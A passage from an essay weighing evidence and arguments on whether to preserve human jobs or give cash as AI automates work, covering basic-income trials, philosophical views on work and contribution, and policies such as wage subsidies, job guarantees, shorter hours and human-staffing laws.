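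Unlike the workers in Jacobs's survey, lottery winners can have the money without leaving their jobs, and many use it to work less. Swedish winners cut their hours or took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and winners use about 11 per cent of their unearned income to buy free time over their lives. Most people seem to want a job that takes up less of their life, which neither the clerk's subsidy nor his cash offer would give him. A better offer would let him work two days a week at the firm and make up the rest of his income.

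### Living on a spouse's income

People who depend on a spouse also live without a wage, though many of them work hard at home. One study found that mothers' wellbeing depended mostly on whether they were doing what they wanted. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, worse even than those who worked because they needed the money but would have preferred to be at home.

Financial dependence on a spouse has dangers even for someone who chose it. Chan and colleagues cite research in which women with their own income were more likely to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because many women had given up years of earnings to raise children. Married men who depend entirely on their wives' income also report more distress than those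 who earn about half of the household's income.

If a government can stop the clerk's payments whenever it likes, he has the same reason to keep quiet as a wife with no money of her own or a Gulf citizen in a public job. A pension is safer because it is a legal claim that the pensioner has already earned. Defenders of the post-work view who want people to live on a basic income therefore need to make that income hard for governments to take away.

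### What happens when people receive cash

Lottery winners are self-selected and pensioners are old, so trials that give money to working-age people at random are a useful check. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) evaluated one of the largest, the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois. The trial paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and paid a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. All participants were between 21 and 40 when it began. The larger payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40 per cent.

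Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, or roughly 5 per cent less, and their partners cut back by about the same amount. Recipients were also 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in work. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and hardly any on childcare or job searches, and they did not find better jobs. For each dollar they received, their household's other income fell by about 28 cents.

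Recipients were happier than the control group in the first year. The difference had faded by the second year, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Vivalt and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper that recipients also came to value work more and to think worse of people who do not work. So three years of payments did not weaken the norm that people should work, at least among people who mostly still had jobs.

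The German trial that gave single people €1,200 a month had better results. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found that recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and their sense of purpose by 0.25. Most of the gain in wellbeing remained 18 months after the payments stopped. Recipients slept more, saw more of their friends and gave some of the money away. They did not leave work, according to Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, although a few seem to have moved to part-time jobs.

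Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments had larger effects because each recipient lived alone and controlled all the money, whereas the American payments went to households of about three people. Germany's public health insurance and other benefits may also have helped. The German trial was much smaller. Its 107 recipients were chosen from more than two million applicants and may have felt unusually lucky, although Bohmann and colleagues argue that neither such feelings nor disappointment in the control group explains the results.

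Most other American trials have been smaller. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 since 2017. In the 30 that assigned people at random and reported on employment, the share in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 paid 500 people or more, so many of the estimates are rough. *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*, which studies a trial in Compton, California, found that full-time workers kept working as before, while part-timers' participation in the labour market fell by 13 percentage points. Perhaps people who are less attached to their jobs are the first to leave.

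None of these trials shows how people fare without work, because the payments were too small and ended too soon for most people to give up their jobs. *On the UBI Paper*, a commentary on the OpenResearch results, argues that we can learn little from the study about a world in which recipients could not earn a living. That is true of the results on working hours, since nobody would worry that a basic income discouraged people from doing jobs that machines did better. The finding that recipients' gains in happiness faded is more relevant, because it suggests that people get used to extra money and that those without work would need something else as well.

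### Two readings of the evidence

Defenders of the post-work view can explain most of these results by choice and social norms. Willing retirees and mothers who want to be at home do well, while people forced into the same position by an employer or circumstances do badly. Unemployed people recover when society stops expecting them to work. On this view, most people without jobs should be fine in a future society that lets them choose how to live and thinks no less of them for not working.

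The retirement finding supports the part about norms much better than the part about choice. Hetschko and colleagues report that unemployed Germans gained even more when outside events, rather than their own choice, led them to retire. Forced retirement seems to be bad for people who want to keep their jobs but good for unemployed people who are expected to look for work.

Defenders of the intrinsic-value view can reply that every group that does well either worked for decades or lives among people who work. Pensioners have had careers, and many people see retirement as a reward for that work. Germans who retired early because of unemployment generally needed at least 15 years of pension insurance. Most lottery winners and trial recipients still had jobs. Contented mothers at home are raising children, which is work, and usually have partners who earn. No study covers a large group of healthy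 adults who have never worked and do not expect to.

This is a good reason not to treat pensioners as proof that a society without jobs would be happy, but it does not show that such a society would be miserable. The landed gentry of nineteenth-century England may have come closest to one, since taking a job would have lowered their standing, but nobody surveyed their satisfaction, and a basic income would not buy their power or their servants. Among the Rohingya refugees, few of whom had formal work, receiving cash without a job barely reduced depression. This is weak evidence against the idea that idleness is harmless when it is shared, because the refugees had also lost their homes and could not leave the camps freely.

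Chan and colleagues suggest studying people who save hard to retire in their thirties or forties, and poorer societies where many people have long lacked formal jobs. Early retirees would not settle the question, because they chose to retire and worked to make it possible. Young people in places with few jobs would be more informative, if researchers could separate the effects of joblessness from those of poverty.

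Whether being out of work harms people mostly because of social norms or because they need work itself hardly matters for a clerk of 60. He has worked for decades, his friends are retiring too, and a pension would probably suit him as well as a subsidised job. The question matters much more for his granddaughter, who may leave school when there is little paid work. If norms cause most of the harm, she needs a secure income and neighbours who do not look down on her. If people need work itself, she also needs years of being useful to others, and nobody knows whether two hours a week at the hospital would be enough for someone who had never worked more than that.

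## Is it fair to make others pay for preserving human jobs?

If the clerk's granddaughter does need work, other people would have to support her job through higher taxes, higher prices or worse service. Many of them would have less money than she does. A hospital cleaner earning $22,000 a year, for example, would pay taxes that help keep the insurance clerk in a $30,000 job that a machine could do.

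Worse service is harder to defend than higher taxes, because the harm falls on whoever happens to need the service that day. If the clerk checks 5,000 claims a year and wrongly rejects 2 per cent, while the machine would wrongly reject 1 per cent, keeping him means that another 50 families a year have to fight for money the insurer owes them. Those families can at least appeal, but if a government kept a radiologist who missed more tumours than a machine did, some patients would die as a result.

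### Why jobs and not cash?

In "Is Work Special?" (1990), Arneson asked whether the state should offer jobs as a right to able-bodied poor people who stay unemployed, or give them money to spend as they choose. He judged policies by how well, and how equally well, people's lives go, and by that standard cash has an obvious advantage. One man might use it to take a course, another to buy a van and start a business, and another to spend more time with his children, whereas a job gives all of them the same thing.

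About half of the workers in Jacobs's survey would leave their jobs for 80 per cent of their salary. If the clerk is one of them, the government could offer him $24,000 a year to leave, $3,000 less than the subsidy costs. The firm would spend $3,000 on the machine, as much as it now spends on him. By his own judgement he would be at least as well off, and taxpayers would save money. Anyone who still wants to keep him at the desk has to believe that he misjudges his own interests, that his work benefits others in ways the firm does not pay for, or that he has a claim to work that money cannot satisfy.

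Arneson also answered an objection based on "efficiency wages". Some economists think firms pay more than they have to so that workers have something to lose by slacking. If anyone who was fired could get a guaranteed job, the threat of dismissal would be weaker, and firms might have to raise wages and hire fewer people. Arneson replied that a basic income would weaken the threat too, so the objection is no reason to prefer cash to guaranteed jobs.

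### Is it paternalist to favour work?

A policy is paternalist if it overrides people's judgement for their own good. It seems paternalist for a government to spend $27,000 on the clerk's job but refuse him $24,000 to leave it.

Many liberal philosophers also think the state should be neutral about how people live, so it should not favour people who want to work over people who want to surf. John Rawls thought that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves. Van Parijs replied in "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" (1991) that good jobs are scarce, so the people who hold them have more than their share of something valuable. The surfer leaves his share to others, and they owe him something for it. If Van Parijs is right, it is fair to tax people with jobs to support those without, and the case gets stronger as machines make jobs scarcer. But his argument supports giving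 people money to live on while they surf or do low-paid work, rather than preserving jobs.

Governments already favour paid work. Cholbi points out that schools increasingly aim to make children employable and that parties of every kind treat full employment as a central goal. Those policies may partly explain the clerk's preference for a job, or his neighbours' contempt for his cash. This weakens the objection that job subsidies would bias a neutral system, but it does not show that governments should favour work even more.

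In 1987, Arneson imagined a fair and efficient economy of worker-run firms, asked whether the state should do anything more to make work meaningful, and answered "No!" In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (2009), he allowed that there could be paternalist reasons for the state to favour certain kinds of work, or perfectionist ones, which rest on the belief that some ways of living are better than others regardless of what people prefer.

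Paternalism is sometimes reasonable. Many countries make workers save for a pension because people tend to put off saving. If Jahoda was right that people notice the latent benefits of work only after losing them, the clerk could be making a similar mistake when he takes the cash. But a government could guard against that without overruling him by paying him the $24,000 and promising him a public job if he asked for one within two years. That would give him time to learn what life without work is like.

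### What about people who cannot work?

Politicians who defend jobs often talk about the dignity of work. The People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, objects that this demeans everyone without a job. In 2016, 48 per cent of Americans did no work in the labour market and 33 per cent worked full time or more. Among disabled people of working age, about 60 per cent did not work. Supporters of jobs usually say they mean only people who are able to work. The think tank replies that ability matters when deciding whom to expect to work, but that if lacking a job makes people undignified, it does so whether or not they are able to work.

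The objection is decisive against anyone who ties a person's worth to a job, but weaker against the claim that work is good for people. Someone can think a man too ill to work is missing something without thinking he matters less, just as someone can think music enriches life without thinking less of deaf people. The 48 per cent also includes children and pensioners, who lose no standing by not working, because nobody expects them to have jobs.

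If a government launches a job programme with speeches about how work gives people dignity, a woman whose illness keeps her at home will take this to mean that she has none, and so will her neighbours. That insult harms her social standing. She also pays sales tax like everyone else, but a government that spends its budget for displaced workers on jobs will spend none of it on her. It is fairer to defend such a programme by saying that many people want to work and that the town needs the work done.

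### Is contributing a matter of justice?

The philosophers Paul Gomberg and Michael Sandel argue for providing work on the basis of what both call contributive justice. Their arguments do not depend on work being good for the worker. Gomberg argued in *How to Make Opportunity Equal* (2007) that justice concerns what people have the chance to contribute as well as what they receive. He wanted everyone to share routine work so that everyone would also have time for skilled work that earns esteem. Sandel argued in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that compensating people for lost wages does not replace the chance they had as producers to win recognition for supplying what others need.

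If a government offered citizens $500 a year to give up their votes, many would accept, but most people would still think the offer unjust because voting is part of being an equal member of society. If contributing to society is like voting in this way, a government that provides chances to contribute is no more paternalist than one that runs elections. It does not have to claim that contributing makes people happy, or force anyone to do it.

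But a chance to contribute, like a vote, is worth having only if it counts. A clerk whose work saves his firm $3,000 a year contributes something like a tenth as much as everyone else, and checking forms that a machine has already settled changes nothing. So contributive justice gives much more support to helping him into work that people need than to preserving his old job. A right to contribute might also help him find that work.

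Gomberg's idea of sharing bears on automation because the people who keep needed jobs may be the ones who already have the most interesting work. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns say that justice in production means distributing the benefits and burdens of work in a way that treats people as moral equals. If surgeons and engineers stay in demand while clerks and drivers get cash, it would be fairer for the surgeons to work three days a week and train more people to do the rest. The training would be expensive, and patients could reasonably object if the new surgeons were worse.

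### Do people need jobs to have bargaining power?

People who live on payments instead of wages cannot go on strike. Joanna Bryson, who teaches about AI and politics at the Hertie School in Berlin, has argued that being paid for a skill makes people more secure because others come to depend on them. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), she suspects that some basic income enthusiasts think most people's efforts are worth little. She adds that funders who can no longer afford the payments can cut them off.

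The danger is greatest when the government makes the payments. A government that needs its people's labour and taxes has to keep them reasonably content, and its soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines supplied the revenue and the force, people living on a basic income would have much less to withhold, as citizens of the Gulf states already do.

This is a serious argument for keeping people necessary, but the clerk's subsidised job does not make him necessary. If he went on strike, the firm would switch on the machine. He also depends on the government as much as he would if he took the cash, because either way it pays him $24,000 or more a year and could stop.

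While employers still need workers, cash payments can increase workers' bargaining power. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) uses an economic model to show that unconditional payments lead people to work less, which makes labour scarcer and raises wages. Someone who receives $1,000 a month can more easily turn down a bad employer. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that policies favouring employers have done far more than technology to hold down American wages. On that view, stronger unions and labour standards would help workers now, whatever AI does later.

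### Four ways to pay for human work

Governments can pay for human work in several ways, which place different demands on workers and everyone else. The table compares them on five tests.

| Test | Wage subsidies | Job guarantees | Shorter hours | Laws requiring a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people want the output? | Yes, though a machine may supply it for less | Depends on the jobs | Yes, if people still do part of the work better | They want the product, but perhaps not the human |
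| Is taking part voluntary? | Yes | Yes, if people who refuse keep their benefits | Not for workers who want longer hours | Not for firms or customers |
| Is the pay ordinary? | Yes | Usually the minimum wage | Yes by the hour, though weekly pay may fall | Yes |
| Can people leave? | Yes, but the money stays with the job | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few similar jobs exist elsewhere |
| Who bears the cost? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Workers, firms or customers | Customers |

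### Wage subsidies

Korinek and Juelfs asked when a government that wanted everyone's lives to go as well as possible would pay people to work. Workers already take account of the benefits they know about. If the clerk loves his job and has enough to live on, he can offer to do it for the $1.50 an hour that the machine costs, and nobody needs to subsidise him. So even if the intrinsic-value view is true, it does not by itself justify a subsidy. Korinek and Juelfs found two things that would: benefits to other people, and benefits that the worker overlooks. In simplified notation, the right subsidy for an hour's work is:

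```
s = [E + (A − Â)] / u
```

E is the benefit an hour's work gives other people apart from its output, such as company for colleagues. A is the job's actual benefit to the worker, Â is the benefit he thinks it has, and u is how much an extra dollar adds to his wellbeing. Suppose that for the clerk E is 2 points of wellbeing, A is 5, Â is 4 and u is half a point. The subsidy is then (2 + (5 − 4)) ÷ 0.5, or $6 an hour. His present subsidy of $27,000 comes to $13.50 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, more than twice as much.

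With the $6, the firm and the government together would pay him $7.50 an hour, and he could decide whether that was worth his time. This is fair only if he has another income, so in their model the government makes sure people can live without working.

The subsidy can also be negative. If the clerk overrates how much he needs the job, A is smaller than Â. If his job helps maintain the expectation that makes unemployed people ashamed, E may be negative. Nobody has measured these numbers, and Korinek and Juelfs note that people disagree about what work does for society, so a government that set the subsidy would be imposing some people's views on others. They suggest supporting jobs for people who want them during the transition, but think that in the long run society may do better to provide company, structure and purpose in other ways.

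*Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has called for tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. Such incentives are expensive for each job they save because they also cover jobs that firms would have kept anyway. If a tax credit pays firms $5,000 for each of 100 clerks, and the firms would have kept 80 of them without it, the government spends $500,000 to save 20 jobs, or $25,000 for each.

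Amodei also proposed wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If the clerk moved to a $20,000 job at the hospital, the insurance would replace part of his lost pay. Wage insurance passes the tests better than a subsidy to the insurer, because it would support him in work that somebody needs.

A government can also stop making human workers artificially expensive. Estlund (2018), in *What Should We Do After Work?*, argues that much of employment law works like a tax on human labour, because firms have to pay for benefits that machines do not need. She would keep the benefits but, where possible, move their cost away from employers. Suppose a firm pays $8,000 a year for a worker's health insurance. If general taxation paid for it, employing that worker would cost the firm $8,000 less, and the worker could quit without losing cover. The subsidy would not make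 the job a form of charity, since everyone would get the same insurance.

### Job guarantees

A job guarantee can offer work that people want done, and participants can leave without losing a special subsidy. In Austria, the guaranteed jobs cost the government about €135 more per person each month than paying the same income in cash would have.

The People's Policy Project doubts that guaranteed jobs can be good ones. It argues that because workers come and go with the economy, a programme can hardly rely on them for anything essential, so their tasks have to be ones that people could do without. It also cites an Australian study in which unemployed people's mental health improved by 3.3 points if they moved into good jobs, but worsened by 5.6 points if they moved into bad jobs and by only 1.0 if they stayed unemployed. People who end up in bad jobs may have other troubles that affect their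 mental health, but the result is a good reason to let people refuse a guaranteed job without losing their benefits.

The criticism leaves out the large amount of work that is useful but not essential. A town can manage without volunteers to drive old people to the shops, but it is much better with them. Organisers in Gramatneusiedl found enough work of this kind for their small programme, but finding it for millions of people would be harder, as officials in Paris learned in 1848.

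### Shorter hours

Suppose an office has 100 clerks who each work 40 hours a week, and a machine takes over a fifth of the work. The remaining 3,200 hours could keep 80 clerks busy full time, or all 100 for 32 hours each. Sharing the hours keeps all 100 clerks doing needed work, so the make-work objection does not apply. It also gives them shorter hours, which many lottery winners chose when they could afford to.

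Somebody has to bear the cost. If the clerks' weekly pay falls with their hours, each loses a fifth of it. If it stays the same, the firm pays 25 per cent more for each hour, which gives it a reason to buy more machines. The hours may also be hard to share out, because a firm cannot easily split a specialist's job and some workers need all the hours they can get.

The Center for American Progress (2024) suggests lowering the number of hours that counts as full time and restoring overtime pay, which makes long hours expensive for employers. The salary threshold guaranteed overtime to 63 per cent of full-time salaried workers in 1975 and now guarantees it to fewer than 15 per cent. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, wants to go further with a tax on automation, which firms could avoid by giving workers a 32-hour week at full pay, cutting prices or paying the workers they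 displace. Santens, who supports a basic income, bases the case for the tax on economists' argument that competition pushes firms to automate even when they know it will hurt them all.

Shorter hours work best as a response to partial automation. If the machine did 95 per cent of the work, each clerk would have two hours of work a week, which might be enough to be useful but not enough to live on.

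### Laws that require a human

A government can protect jobs by forbidding the machines that would replace workers. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, and drivers there still have to wait for an attendant. Mosley (2026), in *AI and the Jobless Future*, says the state introduced the ban to preserve attendants' jobs, although officially it is a safety law. New Jersey is now the only state with such a ban.

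Oregon passed a similar ban on self-service gasoline in 1951. In 2023 the state let drivers everywhere fill their own tanks, but stations in the more populous counties must staff at least as many pumps as they open for self-service and charge the same price at both.

Keeping gas station attendants costs each driver little. If a station sells 3,000 gallons a day and spends $300 of that day's revenue on attendants, this adds 10 cents a gallon, or $50 a year for someone who buys 500 gallons. But the charge takes no account of income. A home carer who drives between clients pays several times as much as a lawyer who takes the train. Few drivers know what they pay for attendants, whereas taxpayers can look up what a job guarantee costs.

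Some drivers want an attendant to pump their gas, especially in the rain or if they have trouble getting out of the car. But Mosley had not seen a full-service station in years, which suggests that most drivers elsewhere would not pay extra for one. Oregon's rule is fairer than New Jersey's because it lets drivers choose, although people who fill their own tanks still help pay the attendants.

Many laws that require human workers have better reasons. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* notes that the United States already has minimum staffing rules for air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and many states limit the number of children per teacher. It proposes similar rules for other care workers. These rules protect passengers, neighbours and children, so they would make sense even if none of the workers needed a job, while the petrol law would make much less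 sense. Minimum staffing rules can also preserve work whose value depends on a human doing it.

A law requiring a human worker restores workers' bargaining power, which subsidies cannot do. If New Jersey's gas station attendants all went on strike, stations could not legally let drivers pump their own gas. But the attendants would depend on the legislature, which could repeal the law.

Korinek and Juelfs describe a more flexible rule that would require companies to hire a certain number of people per million dollars of profit or pay a penalty. Firms could choose the jobs and would have a reason to make them pleasant, since people accept lower pay for work they enjoy. Shareholders would bear more of the cost than drivers do. But a firm that hired people only to avoid the penalty would be running a private job guarantee, and its workers might well suspect that this was why they were hired.

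### Full employment or an AI dividend?

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, is setting up an Economic Dignity Lab at Georgetown University to work on such questions (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In *On AI* (November 2026), Sperling argued that the government should aim for full employment if AI destroys many jobs. He was replying to proposals for an "AI dividend", which would give every American an equal share of the gains in cash or company stock.

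Sperling agrees that the gains should be shared widely, but he objects that supporters of equal payments underrate the purpose and company people get from work, and neglect how full employment raises wages and strengthens workers. The payments would also probably use up money that could create jobs, including jobs the country badly needs in care and in giving people second chances.

Sperling's main historical example is Franklin Roosevelt. Aides told Roosevelt that cheques would cost less than the New Deal job programmes, but he wanted to preserve unemployed people's self-respect as well as keep them alive. Sperling adds that people who took part in the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men on conservation projects, went on to live longer and earn 4.6 per cent more. This is encouraging, but the Corps also fed, housed and trained them, so the results do not show that work did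 more for them than money would have.

Sperling also cites a poll in which 70 per cent of Americans feared that AI would reduce job opportunities, but people who fear losing a job may mostly fear losing the wage. His argument about taxpayers is better. He writes that Roosevelt expected the New Deal to be more sustainable if taxpayers believed that recipients were doing their part. By the same reasoning, a dividend that taxpayers resent may not last. But Sperling condemns work requirements that punish people who are ill or caring for relatives, and he wants the government to recognise and pay for much more care work. A woman who received a wage for looking after her father would be in much the same position as someone living on a basic income, except that she would be getting the money in return for work.

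Sperling's proposal would do little to preserve the clerk's old job. He wants to create jobs doing work that people need, and most of them would pass the tests that a subsidised desk job fails.

Ten days later, Mureithi (2026) made the case for a basic income in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, though not in reply to Sperling. Mureithi argues that people should not have to depend entirely on paid work for a decent standard of living, and that the deeper question is who benefits when companies produce more with fewer workers. Mureithi accepts that cash cannot solve every problem and that a large payment would be expensive. Mureithi also argues that technology companies should not be able to use a basic income to buy public acceptance while they keep the ownership and the gains.

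This answers part of Sperling's case, because full employment does not directly help people who cannot take a job, but it does not answer his point about crowding out. If the government raised $1 trillion a year from AI companies and shared it equally among about 330 million Americans, each would get roughly $3,000 a year, too little to live on. The same money could fund 20 million jobs at $50,000 each, including the cost of running them, but a disabled woman who could not do one would get nothing.

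The government could also pay $25,000 a year to 40 million people who had little or no other income. Matt Bruenig, founder of the People's Policy Project, takes a similar view in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026). He points out that Americans already move from a job into joblessness over 60 million times a year, and argues that generous unemployment benefits, child allowances and public health care would handle job losses caused by AI like any others. The clerk would get far more from such a benefit than from an equal dividend, but he would have to tell the government that he had no job, and his neighbours might find out.
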